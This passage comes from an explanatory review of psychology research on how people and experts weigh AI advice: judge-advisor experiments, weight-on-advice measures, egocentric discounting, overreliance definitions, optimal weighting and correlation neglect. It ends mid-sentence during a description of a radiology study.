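# How experts use AI estimates: weight on advice, anchoring and overreliance

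## Background: experts, AI estimates and the judge-advisor experiment

Many professionals have to estimate numbers that nobody yet knows. A doctor estimates a patient's risk of cancer, an auditor how much of a client's lending will not be repaid, and an intelligence analyst the chance that a war will end by spring. AI systems now supply such estimates too, and an expert may see the AI's figure before settling on her own. Psychologists have studied for decades how people combine their own estimates with someone else's, at first with human advisors and later with statistical models and AI. They study how far people move toward the advice and whether doing so improves their judgment.

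An analyst might put the chance of a ceasefire within three months at 30%, see an AI's estimate of 60%, and revise hers to 40%. She has moved a third of the way to the AI's estimate. That may be too little if the AI's record is much better than hers, or about right if the AI drew on the same news reports she had already read. The 60% may also rest on an account of talks that never took place, an error she would have caught had she checked. Or she may have learned nothing from the AI and raised her estimate only because she had seen a higher number. People often call several of these "overreliance", though they have different causes and probably different remedies. An experimenter who sees only the three numbers cannot tell which one occurred.

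### The judge-advisor experiment

Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the experimental design that most of this research uses. A "judge" makes the decision and answers for it, while an "advisor" supplies an estimate or a recommendation. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, writes that they wanted to fill a gap in psychology, which had studied people deciding alone and groups of equals deciding together. Neither matches a situation where one person is responsible for the decision and the other only offers an opinion, such as a patient consulting a specialist or a manager consulting her staff.

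The procedure has three steps:

1. The judge answers a question alone.
2. The judge sees the advisor's answer to the same question.
3. The judge gives a final answer, and is free to keep the old one, adopt the advisor's or land anywhere else.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical judge-advisor experiment. Thirty undergraduates answered fifteen questions about the dates of historical events, giving a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 95% chance of containing the true year. They then answered the same questions again, this time seeing their own earlier answer and the answer of an advisor identified only by a letter. In Yaniv's sample question, on the year the Suez Canal opened, the student had said 1905 and "advisor K" had said 1830. A computer drew the advisors' answers at random from fifty estimates that other students had given in an earlier study.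 The students weren't told the correct answers during the experiment. They earned one shekel, then worth about 30 US cents, for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

The payment gives judges a reason to use the advice as well as they can, though the stakes of a shekel are much lower than those of a diagnosis. Not every study ties pay to accuracy. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, paid students a flat five euros to estimate airline distances between European capitals. One group in their experiment gave a first and a second estimate with no advice in between. People sometimes change their estimates simply because they are asked twice, and without such a group an experimenter can mistake those changes for the influence of the advisor.

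Researchers need an initial estimate to measure how far people move toward the advice, but asking for one also changes what people do. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, cover 143 studies and report that people who had not first made their own estimate ended up closer to the advisor's. The standard design therefore probably understates how closely an expert would follow the software's estimate in a workplace where she sees it before forming a view.

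Treffenstädt points out that in many of these experiments no advisor is present, and the judge instead sees computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier study. This made it easy to put an AI in the advisor's place. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, picked out the features the AI had highlighted (to check that they had read it), and predicted and rated their confidence again. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a "City Manager Game" in which players make a forecast from information on a card, receive advice labelled as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert, and forecast again. In one part of the game the advice appears automatically. In another,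 players see the personal AI's advice only if they enter a code before time runs out. Kämmer and colleagues note that most advice experiments use only the first arrangement, so they measure how people use advice they are given and reveal little about who would seek it.

### Weight on advice

To compare movements across questions, researchers divide the distance that the judge moved by the distance that she could have moved:

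weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For the analyst this is (40 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 10/30, or one third. If she had stayed at 30%, the weight would be 0, and if she had gone to 60%, it would be 1. A weight of 0.5 means that she moved halfway to the advice. The weight doesn't depend on the units or the direction of the change. If Yaniv's student had moved from 1905 to 1880 on seeing advisor K's 1830, the weight would be (−25) / (−75), again one third. The measure has some problems, such as having no value when the advice equals the judge's first estimate, but in more than 95% of Yaniv's cases the final estimate fell between the initial one and the advice, where the formula works as intended.

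The researcher infers the "weight" from three numbers. The analyst may not have weighed anything. She might have reread her notes, found a reason for optimism that she had missed, and arrived at 40% without considering the AI's estimate.

Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, separates judgment tasks, where the judge estimates a quantity or the probability of an event, from choice tasks, where she picks one of several options. Choices offer no distance to measure, so researchers usually report what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. This measure is less precise because it misses any shift that doesn't change the answer. If the analyst had to say only whether a ceasefire was more likely than not, she would have answered "no" both times, and the data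 would not have shown her ten-point shift. Treffenstädt says this is why advice researchers often prefer numerical tasks.

### When following advice is a mistake

One advantage of choice tasks is that the advice is either right or wrong, and the judge either follows it or does not. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the outcomes for cases where only the person or only the AI starts with the correct answer.

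| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right, person was wrong | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong, person was right | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

In this sense overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Researchers calculate the rate of each by dividing the number of errors by the number of chances to make them, so the result depends heavily on what they count as a chance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AI systems. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second figure is low partly because it counts cases where the team saw a correct AI answer and so could not be misled. When the two AIs agreed on a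 wrong answer, the rate rose above 10%.

Researchers also disagree about what to do when person and AI make the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used a broad definition, under which anyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice has over-relied. Another ten counted only people who began with a different answer and so had something to decide. (The remaining two asked whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the person.)

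The choice of definition can greatly change the measured rate of overreliance. Suppose a doctor classifies 100 scans with an AI that is wrong on 20 of them. On 8 of the 20, she had already made the same error and sticks to it. On the other 12 she was right at first, but on 3 of those she switches to the AI's wrong answer. The broad definition counts all 11 scans on which she ends up agreeing with the AI's error, or 55% of the 20. The narrow one counts only the 3 switches, or 25% of the 12 scans she first got right. The narrow count is better for measuring how the AI affected her judgment, since it leaves out errors she would have made anyway. A hospital might still care about the other 8, because it may have bought the AI to catch such errors and the AI confirmed them instead.

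With numerical estimates the table stops working, because two estimates can both be wrong and still be useful together. The Suez Canal opened in 1869. The student's 1905 was 36 years too late and advisor K's 1830 was 39 years too early, so adopting the advice would have made things slightly worse and ignoring it would have gained nothing. The midpoint, 1867.5, misses by a year and a half. Neither "follow" nor "reject" describes what a sensible judge should have done here. For estimates, therefore, overreliance has to mean giving the advice more weight than its accuracy justifies, and underreliance giving it less. (How much weight accuracy does justify is a question of its own, and the answer is not always one half.)

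An expert can over-rely on an AI by the first meaning but not by the second. Suppose the AI is right nine times in ten, while the expert is right six times in ten and cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. If she always follows the AI, she follows wrong advice in a tenth of her cases, and by the table she over-relies in those where her own answer was right. Yet she could hardly do better, and by the second meaning she gives the AI no more weight than it deserves.

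A single move toward advice therefore cannot show whether the move was a mistake. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the ceasefire happens, the analyst's original 30% would have scored 0.49 and her revised 40% scores 0.36, so the AI's estimate helped her, and adopting its 60% would have helped more, scoring 0.16. If the war continues, her 30% would have scored 0.09 and her 40% scores 0.16, so the AI's estimate hurt her. But she made the same decision on the same evidence in both cases. The failure of the ceasefire would not even show that the AI's 60% was a bad forecast, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. Judging her move an error would require a long run of forecasts from her and from the AI, the outcomes of all of them, and some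 idea of how much of their information they share.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance* notes that some researchers avoid the problem by comparing only the average accuracy of people with and without the AI. That comparison is useful, but it addresses a different question, because if the AI is much better than the people it advises, their average accuracy will rise even if they copy it blindly.

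### Which experts, and which AI

The judges in most of these experiments have been students and members of the public. Kämmer and colleagues describe the usual laboratory study as one in which such a person receives an anonymous peer's opinion and decides within minutes. Research on AI also relies on novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. About half of the 22 papers list this as a limitation. There are good reasons to doubt that the results apply to experts, who know more about the question, may have a professional reputation to protect, and have usually used software that failed them.

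Experts such as doctors, auditors, forecasters and government officials make estimates for a living, but not all of them find out how good their estimates are. A forecaster in a tournament gets a score, while an official who judged a threat to be serious and acted on it may never learn whether the judgment was right.

Medicine suits the judge-advisor design because researchers can often establish the right answer independently. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. The experts first did this alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. In each round, they worked under time pressure on half of the images. The task is close to the experts' real work, and the design yields a first estimate, a piece of advice and a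 final estimate for every image. However, the study covers only 28 people and one task. Rosbach and colleagues say that even in medicine, few studies of how AI biases judgment have tested the clinicians who would use the system.

The advisor has changed more than the judge. In 1995 Lim and O'Connor, whose experiment Yaniv cites, gave people statistical forecasts to combine with their own. Later systems have included risk scores for general practitioners and image models like the one in the pathology study, which produce little more than a number or a label. A language model can also generate reasons for its number. An analyst who asks one about the ceasefire may get an estimate of 60% with four paragraphs on troop movements and the state of the talks, which she can check but which may also persuade her. In 7 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers simulated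 the AI. Simulation lets them decide exactly when the "AI" will be wrong, but its mistakes may not resemble those of a real system.

The date of a finding therefore matters. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (August 2026) reports an experiment on pension investments from spring 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were among the most capable language models. Most participants moved in the direction the AI recommended but kept considerable weight on their own first choice. People may well still behave this way, though they have had two more years to get used to such systems. It is much less certain that they would be right to hold back in the same way today, because that depends on the quality of the advice, and newer models give better advice on many questions.

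## How far people move toward advice, and why they discount it

People favored their own first answers over advice long before the advice came from AI. In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people to make predictions from a set of cues, giving some much more practice than others. They then tested them with advice instead of feedback on their performance. Final answers moved only about 20–30% of the way to the advice. Everyone gave more weight to advisors with more training than they had. Even experienced judges gave a little weight to novices' advice, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely.

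*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) uses the term egocentric discounting for people's tendency to give their own estimate too much weight, given how accurate it is compared with the advisor's. Participants gave good advice more weight than poor advice but discounted both. They also quickly formed opinions of advisors, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

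In Yaniv's experiment with historical dates, the average weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. They had little reason to favour their own first answers, which were off by 56 years on average, compared with 50 for the advisors' answers. Even so, seeing the advice cut their average error to 45 years. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate that the best weight would have averaged 0.44, but increasing the weight by the missing 0.17 in every judgment would have reduced the remaining error by only another 3–6%. When judge and advisor are about equally good, moving part of the way toward the advice gives most of the benefit. Discounting does much more harm when the advisor is much better. If the advice is almost exactly right, a judge who moves 27% of the way keeps 73% of her original error.

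*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 measurements from 129 data sets, with 17,296 participants. The average weight on advice was 0.39. The true average may be a little lower, because some studies that found low weights appear to have gone unpublished. The weight also differs a great deal from one situation to another, since sampling error accounted for less than 1% of the variation among the 346 measurements.

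Age, gender and national culture did not explain these differences, but the description of the advisor did. People moved 32% of the way toward advisors whose description suggested poor advice, 37% toward those with a neutral description and 48% toward those whose description suggested good advice. Payment for accuracy and the uncertainty of the question also predicted the weight people gave advice when Bailey and colleagues tested each factor alone, but only the description did when they tested all three together. The advisor's actual accuracy may matter too. It also predicted the weight on its own, but Bailey and colleagues left it out of the joint analysis because they could establish it for only 35% of the measurements.

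In the meta-analysis, people who knew nothing useful about the advisor moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, but 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. This difference may be especially relevant to experts, because many of their estimates are of the uncertain kind. The meta-analysis did not test whether the judge's own expertise matters. One of its data sets comes from 199 professionals in Chile and the Netherlands, who gave advice a weight of 0.40, but they were estimating the cost of holidays and furniture.

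### When the average describes nobody

Soll and Larrick showed in 2009 that weights on single judgments tend to cluster at 0, where people keep their own number, and at 1, where they adopt the advisor's, with a third group spread out in between. So even when the average weight is 0.3, many people don't move about a third of the way. Of the 450 judgments in Yaniv's experiment, 58% moved about a third of the way or less and 22% moved about two thirds or more, leaving only a fifth near the middle.

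Suppose ten auditors at one firm each move 30% of the way toward an AI's estimate of a client's bad loans. At another firm, five auditors ignore the AI, four move halfway and one adopts its estimate. The average weight on advice is 0.3 at both firms, but all the auditors at the first use the AI cautiously, while half of those at the second do not use it at all. A manager who wanted to change how the auditors use the AI would need a different approach at each firm.

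Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, therefore model advice-taking in two steps. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only someone who compromises then has to decide how far to move. The average weight follows from both steps:

average weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight among those who compromise

For the second firm this is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. With enough judgments, a researcher can estimate how a change in the advisor or the question affects each part. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment on distances between European capitals and found that people neglected advice close to their own estimate by declining it in the first step. The general discounting arose in the second step, where people who compromised stayed closer to their own number than to the advice.

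In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues later applied the model to more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but responses varied widely across studies and individuals. In some studies, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar model, in which an "activation" step determines whether people move and an "integration" step determines how far. More than 1,100 online workers made judgments such as which period a painting came from or whether a comment was sarcastic. They answered on a sliding scale from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, saw advice and answered again. In the main experiments, they moved the slider noticeably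 in only 34–55% of cases, depending on the task and on whether the advice was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. The label changed how often people moved but not how far.

Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists to judge from a photograph whether to biopsy a patch of skin, then showed them advice from an image model. The model was right 83% of the time, against 68% for the dermatologists on their own. The dermatologists adjusted their answers in about 30% of cases, and their accuracy rose to 74%. Those with more years in practice were less likely to adjust, but experience had no detectable effect on how far they adjusted when they did. If that holds more widely, experienced experts discount advice mostly by not adjusting at all. The evidence is thin, though. The sample is small, and some of the cases without adjustment were not refusals, because a doctor who was already certain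 and whose answer matched the model's could not move any further along the response scale.

### Problems with the measure

The weight on advice is also hard to average. It has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, a small revision can produce an extreme value that isn't a sensible measure of the AI's influence. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of a ceasefire at 30% and the AI's estimate is 31%. If she rereads her notes and settles on 35%, her weight on advice is 5. If she settles on 28%, it is −2.

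Researchers usually clip such cases, counting anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0. This keeps extreme values from dominating the average. But Bailey and colleagues point out that it also biases results toward finding that people take advice, because a move away from the advice counts as no move. Suppose a forecaster ignores advice entirely, but her second estimate is five points higher than her first half the time and five points lower the other half. If the advice is always ten points above her first estimate, her weights are 0.5 and −0.5, which average 0. After clipping they are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25, so she looks like a typical participant in an advice experiment. Since only a few percent of weights usually fall outside the range, clipping probably distorts most published averages much less than this. It could matter more where an expert and an AI often nearly agree.

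Rosbach and colleagues used a different ratio for their pathologists. They divided the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left between her estimate and the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether she moved toward the advice or away from it. If the analyst saw an AI's estimate of 60% and lowered her own from 30% to 20%, she would score 10 / (10 + 40) = 0.2, as though she had moved toward the AI's estimate.

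Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, recommend giving up ratios for single judgments and estimating the weight from many judgments together. In its simplest form, the researcher looks for the value of w that best fits

final estimate = (1 − w) × initial estimate + w × advice + error

In effect, this uses the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice to predict how far they move, so judgments where the two estimates nearly coincide hardly affect the result. In one of the analyst's judgments, the AI's estimate was 30 points from hers and she moved 10 points toward it. In another, it was 1 point away and she moved 5. Averaging the two ratios of movement to distance gives 2.67, while an ordinary least-squares regression gives 0.34. The "mixed-effects" version also lets w vary between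 people and between questions, so researchers can see who takes more advice. In a 2023 conference poster, the same three researchers applied it to an earlier experiment and found that experts gave advice significantly less weight than lay people did.

Regression works less well when the expert and the AI have used the same information, because their estimates then tend to rise and fall together and it is hard to tell which one the final estimate followed. A single w is also an average, so like the ratio, it can hide a mixture of refusals and compromises.

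### Distance, difficulty and power

Advice that is far from a person's own answer tends to get less weight, at least from people who know the subject. In Yaniv's second experiment, the advice was on average 24, 50 or 94 years from the student's own estimate of a date. The better-informed half of the students gave it less weight as the distance grew (0.33, 0.27 and 0.17), but the less-informed half did not (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49). This difference is reasonable up to a point, because only someone who knows roughly when the Suez Canal opened can take a very different date as a sign that the advisor is wrong.

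People can give distant advice little weight and still change their estimates a lot. The better-informed students moved about 8 years toward the nearest advice (a weight of 0.33 × a distance of 24 years) and about 16 years toward the furthest (0.17 × 94). Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, tested this with finer steps of distance. They told 27 students that they would receive advice on distances between European capitals from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier study. In fact, a computer produced the advice by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by 5% to 75%. The further the advice was from a student's estimate, the more kilometres the student moved toward it.

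However, students gave little weight to very near advice as well as to very distant advice. When the advice was only 5% away, they kept their own answer about 80% of the time, presumably because the two numbers seemed practically the same. Schultze and colleagues found that near advice still had an effect that the weights alone would not show, which was to make students more confident in the answers they kept. This added confidence was unjustified, because the advice was just the student's own estimate with a small change.

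Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) found that people with several advisors tended to ignore the opinions furthest from their own and average the rest. People also gave their advisors about the same total weight whether they had two, four or eight, although eight independent opinions are usually much better evidence than two.

Gino and Moore (2007) found that people gave advice too little weight on easy questions and too much on hard ones. They may have overlooked that questions they found hard were often hard for the advisor too. A 2011 study by See, Morrison and colleagues found that people with more power took less advice, whether they held that power at work or an experimenter had made them feel powerful. This was partly because they were more confident in their own judgment. In one of the experiments, the powerful participants were also less accurate. A senior consultant or a minister may therefore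 discount an AI's estimate more than a junior colleague would, even if neither knows more about the question.

### Why people hold back

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but not the advisor's. The student who dated the Suez Canal to 1905 may have half-remembered something about the British in Egypt, but advisor K's answer of 1830 came with no reasons. If Yaniv is right, people with more knowledge should discount advice more. In the first experiment they did, with the better-informed half giving advice a weight of 0.20 and the others 0.33. But the better-informed students were also slightly more accurate than the average advisor, so they would have discounted more anyway if they had a sensible view of their own ability. Yaniv's third experiment supports the explanation better. Half of the advice pointed toward the true date and half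 away from it, and the students weren't told which was which. They gave somewhat more weight to the advice that pointed the right way, presumably because they could recall facts that fitted it.

People may also discount advice because they think they are better judges than others. Yaniv grants that people overrate themselves in many ways, such as in their driving, but doubts that this explains discounting, because his students adjusted their use of advice to how much they knew and how good the advice was. Soll and Mannes (2011) tested both explanations in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*. They compared people revising their own estimate with people combining the estimates of two others, and gave everyone the same feedback about past accuracy. People often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's. Neither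 better access to their own reasons nor a belief in their own superiority adequately explained the difference.

The remaining explanation is that people are attached to their first answer. Yaniv thinks this unlikely because his students answered in private, so they had no need to save face, and they earned money for accuracy. But Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people without an opinion of their own, on questions such as the calories in an orange, weighted other people's estimates evenly, while those who had one stuck to it. This fits attachment, but it fits Yaniv's explanation equally well, because people who haven't tried to answer a question have no reasons to recall.

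Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested whether people favour their own answers because they know the reasons behind them or simply because the answers are theirs. On some questions, they showed participants another person's answer as if it were their own earlier one, and presented their real answer as the advice. Participants favoured the answer they believed was theirs. If they had been relying on their original reasons, they should have favoured the "advice", which those reasons supported. They could have made up new reasons for the switched answer, but time pressure, which should have made that harder, did not weaken the preference. People seem to give an answer some extra weight merely because they think it is their own.

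People may have a good reason to discount advice. *Decision-making for a social world* argues that evolution would favour the habit, because other people sometimes try to mislead us and we generally don't try to mislead ourselves. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* similarly argues that participants would earn more in the laboratory if they took more advice, but that trusting too easily outside it can do them serious harm. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. If it is right, discounting is a sensible general policy that loses money in these experiments.

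If people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, the analyst should move further toward a language model's 60% when it comes with a good account of the peace talks than when she sees only the number. If she favours 30% because it is her own estimate, the account will move her less, and it will matter more whether she settled on a number before seeing the AI's.

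## How much weight an AI estimate deserves

In advice experiments, people move their estimates an average of about 39% of the way toward the advisor's. Whether that is too little depends on how accurate the person's and the advisor's estimates are, and on whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction. For numerical estimates, a short calculation based on these facts gives the ideal weight.

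### The weight that minimises error

Suppose an auditor and an AI each estimate how much of a client's lending will not be repaid. Neither is too high or too low on average. The auditor's typical error is sE and the AI's is sA, where "typical error" means the square root of the average squared error. The correlation between their errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the auditor gives the AI's estimate a weight of w and her own the remaining 1 − w, the average squared error of her final estimate is

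(1 − w)²·sE² + w²·sA² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sE·sA

The last term is there because errors in the same direction don't cancel. Plotted against w, the expression is a U-shaped curve, and setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

w = (sE² − r·sE·sA) / (sE² + sA² − 2r·sE·sA)

Suppose the auditor's typical error is $10 million and the AI's is $5 million. If their errors are unrelated, the ideal weight is 100/125, or 0.8, and her final estimate has a typical error of about $4.5 million. Her estimates are much worse than the AI's, but they should still get a fifth of the weight because her errors cancel some of the AI's. If r is 0.5, the ideal weight is (100 − 25)/(125 − 50), or 1, so her estimate adds nothing and she should adopt the AI's. This happens whenever r equals sA/sE. With a higher correlation, the formula gives a weight above 1 because the AI's estimate then tends to lie between hers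 and the truth, so she should move past it, though few people would know r well enough to try this.

When the auditor and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight on the AI's estimate is one half, however correlated their errors are. The correlation, r, only affects how much she gains from averaging, which cuts the typical error by 29% if r is 0 and by 13% if r is 0.5.

The formula also shows how much accuracy the auditor loses by discounting the AI's estimate. If the errors are unrelated and she gives the AI a weight of 0.35, her typical error is √(0.65² × 100 + 0.35² × 25), or about $6.7 million. That is much better than the $10 million she would get alone, but worse than the $5 million she would get by copying the AI. A plain average would still leave her with an error of $5.6 million. To beat the AI, she would have to give it a weight of more than 0.6.

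The auditor probably doesn't know exactly how much more accurate the AI is than she is. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the formula for unrelated errors and work out what happens when the judge is wrong about relative accuracy. Suppose the auditor thinks the AI's average squared error is three quarters of hers, when it is really one quarter. She gives the AI a weight of 0.57 and ends up with a typical error of about $5.2 million, which is better than averaging but slightly worse than copying the AI. Bednarik and Schultze find that weighting by a rough idea of relative accuracy usually beats averaging, unless the two parties are about equally good or the judge's idea is far off. It also nearly always beats picking one estimate and discarding the other, except when the judge knows the advisor is better but greatly underestimates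 by how much. That situation could become common if AI systems become far more accurate than experts and the experts still think the difference is small.

The calculation assumes that both sets of estimates are unbiased. If the AI's estimates are $3 million too high on average, the auditor should subtract $3 million from each before weighting them. The calculation also assumes that sE, sA and r are known, though in practice the auditor would have to estimate them from past cases.

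For experts, the formula's most important assumption is that one weight suits every case. If the auditor has heard that the client's largest borrower is about to lose its main customer, and this is not in the AI's data, she should give the AI less weight than usual. She should give it more than usual when she has no such information. An expert can do better than the formula if she can tell when the AI is missing something, but she will do worse if she only thinks she can.

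Taking a weighted average of two probabilities can also mislead, because the right answer sometimes lies outside the range between them. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the same patient for unrelated reasons, the chance is 83%, but any weighted average of their two estimates is still 6.5%. If both were instead reacting to the same harmless shadow on the same X-ray, the AI's flag would add almost nothing, and the chance would stay close to 6.5%. So when the AI agrees with her, a doctor needs to know whether it used different evidence.

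### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating two estimates as independent evidence when they rest partly on the same information. Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of how it affects people who use AI. In the model, a person and an AI each have some of the many small pieces of evidence about an unknown quantity, and the "overlap" is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the AI bases its ceasefire forecast on ten reports and the analyst has read nine of them, the overlap is 0.9.

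The model measures information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the average squared error. There are three sources: what anyone would expect before looking at the case (the prior), the person's evidence and the AI's estimate. If they were independent, their precisions would add up to a total T, and the best combined estimate would have an average squared error of 1/T. A person with correlation neglect combines them as though this were true. The evidence that she shares with the AI therefore counts twice, once in her own estimate and once in the AI's, and so do any errors in it. Her actual average squared error is

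1/T + 2 × overlap × (AI precision) / T²

If the prior precision is 1, the human precision is 4 and the AI precision is 2, then T is 7. The person alone has an average squared error of 1/5, or 0.200. Using the AI reduces this to 0.167 if the overlap is 0.3, but increases it to 0.216 if the overlap is 0.9, in which case she would do better without the AI.

Amin and colleagues also calculate that a person who allowed correctly for the overlap would achieve 0.166 and 0.199 in these two cases. Neglecting the overlap therefore makes almost no difference when it is low, and even a perfect user would gain almost nothing from the AI when it is high. The neglect does harm when the AI has little to offer that particular person, however accurate the AI is on its own.

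Whether the person, the AI or the two together do best depends on the overlap and on the AI's precision. For a prior precision of 1 and a human precision of 4, the model gives these ranges of AI precision:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person using the AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never | below 9.3 | above 9.3 |
| 0.7 | below 2 | 2 to 4.8 | above 4.8 |
| 0.9 | below 4 | never | above 4 |

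Even a weak AI helps when the overlap is below one half, but it does harm when the overlap is above one half, where the overlap determines how good the AI must be to help. At an overlap of 0.9 in this example, the best policy switches directly from using the person alone to using the AI alone, with no useful range in between for combining them.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone will eventually outperform a person working with it, however much their evidence overlaps. In the model, this happens entirely because people misuse the AI, since a person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone. The conclusion also assumes that the AI improves by drawing more evidence from the same pool, so the overlap stays about the same. An AI that gains access to a new kind of data, such as a sensor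 reading that no doctor looks at, could reduce the overlap and make joint work more valuable again.

In this model, people give the AI as much weight as its precision would justify if its evidence were independent. Most people in advice experiments give it much less. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second quantity, trust, to a version of the model for yes-or-no decisions. A person with a trust of 1 takes the AI's evidence at full strength, and a person with a trust of 0.5 takes it at half strength.

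Some distrust protects people who double-count. At full trust, AI advice can do harm once the overlap exceeds 0.5, but at half trust it can do harm only above 0.75. In the example above, suppose the person treats the AI's precision as 1 when it is really 2. At an overlap of 0.9, her average squared error falls from 0.216 to 0.203. At an overlap of 0.3, it rises only slightly, from 0.167 to 0.169.

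Distrust does more harm when the AI is strong. In Kong and colleagues' model, with an overlap of one half, the AI alone becomes the best option once it has 1.62 times as much information as a person with full trust, but only 1.41 times as much as one with half trust. Persuading experts to trust an AI more could therefore help or hurt, depending on how good the AI is and how much of its evidence the experts already have.

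Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice exam questions alone and then with one of two language models from 2024. The workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight. The measured overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, so workers had little evidence to count twice. It was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. Kong and colleagues could rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but there was too little of it to estimate how well workers allowed for it.

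They also simulated workers who, whenever they disagreed with the AI, picked the answer more likely to be right given their own confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. This would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7% with GPT-4o, but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. The real workers could read what the model had written and reject answers that made no sense, which the simulated rule could not do. The simple formula leaves out this case-by-case information, which helped more than better weights would have with the weaker model.

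### Radiologists who see an AI's probabilities

The most detailed evidence on how professionals weigh an AI's estimates comes from radiology. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with only the X-ray, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, with the X-ray and an AI's probabilities for various findings, and with all three. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and it did not use clinical history. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

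To learn how the AI changed a judgment, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what the same radiologist would have said without it. Thirty-three radiologists in Vietnam therefore assessed each of their 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repetitions so that they would forget the AI's earlier output. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the findings have no definitive test.

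By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own were 18% closer to them but on average no more accurate. Some radiologists had a chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference. Seeing the clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the standard by 4%. So the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked, and an ideal combination of their judgments with the AI's would have been more accurate than either alone.

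The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's output made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. A radiologist who used the AI correctly might gain nothing from an uncertain prediction, but seeing it should not make her less accurate on average.

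Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

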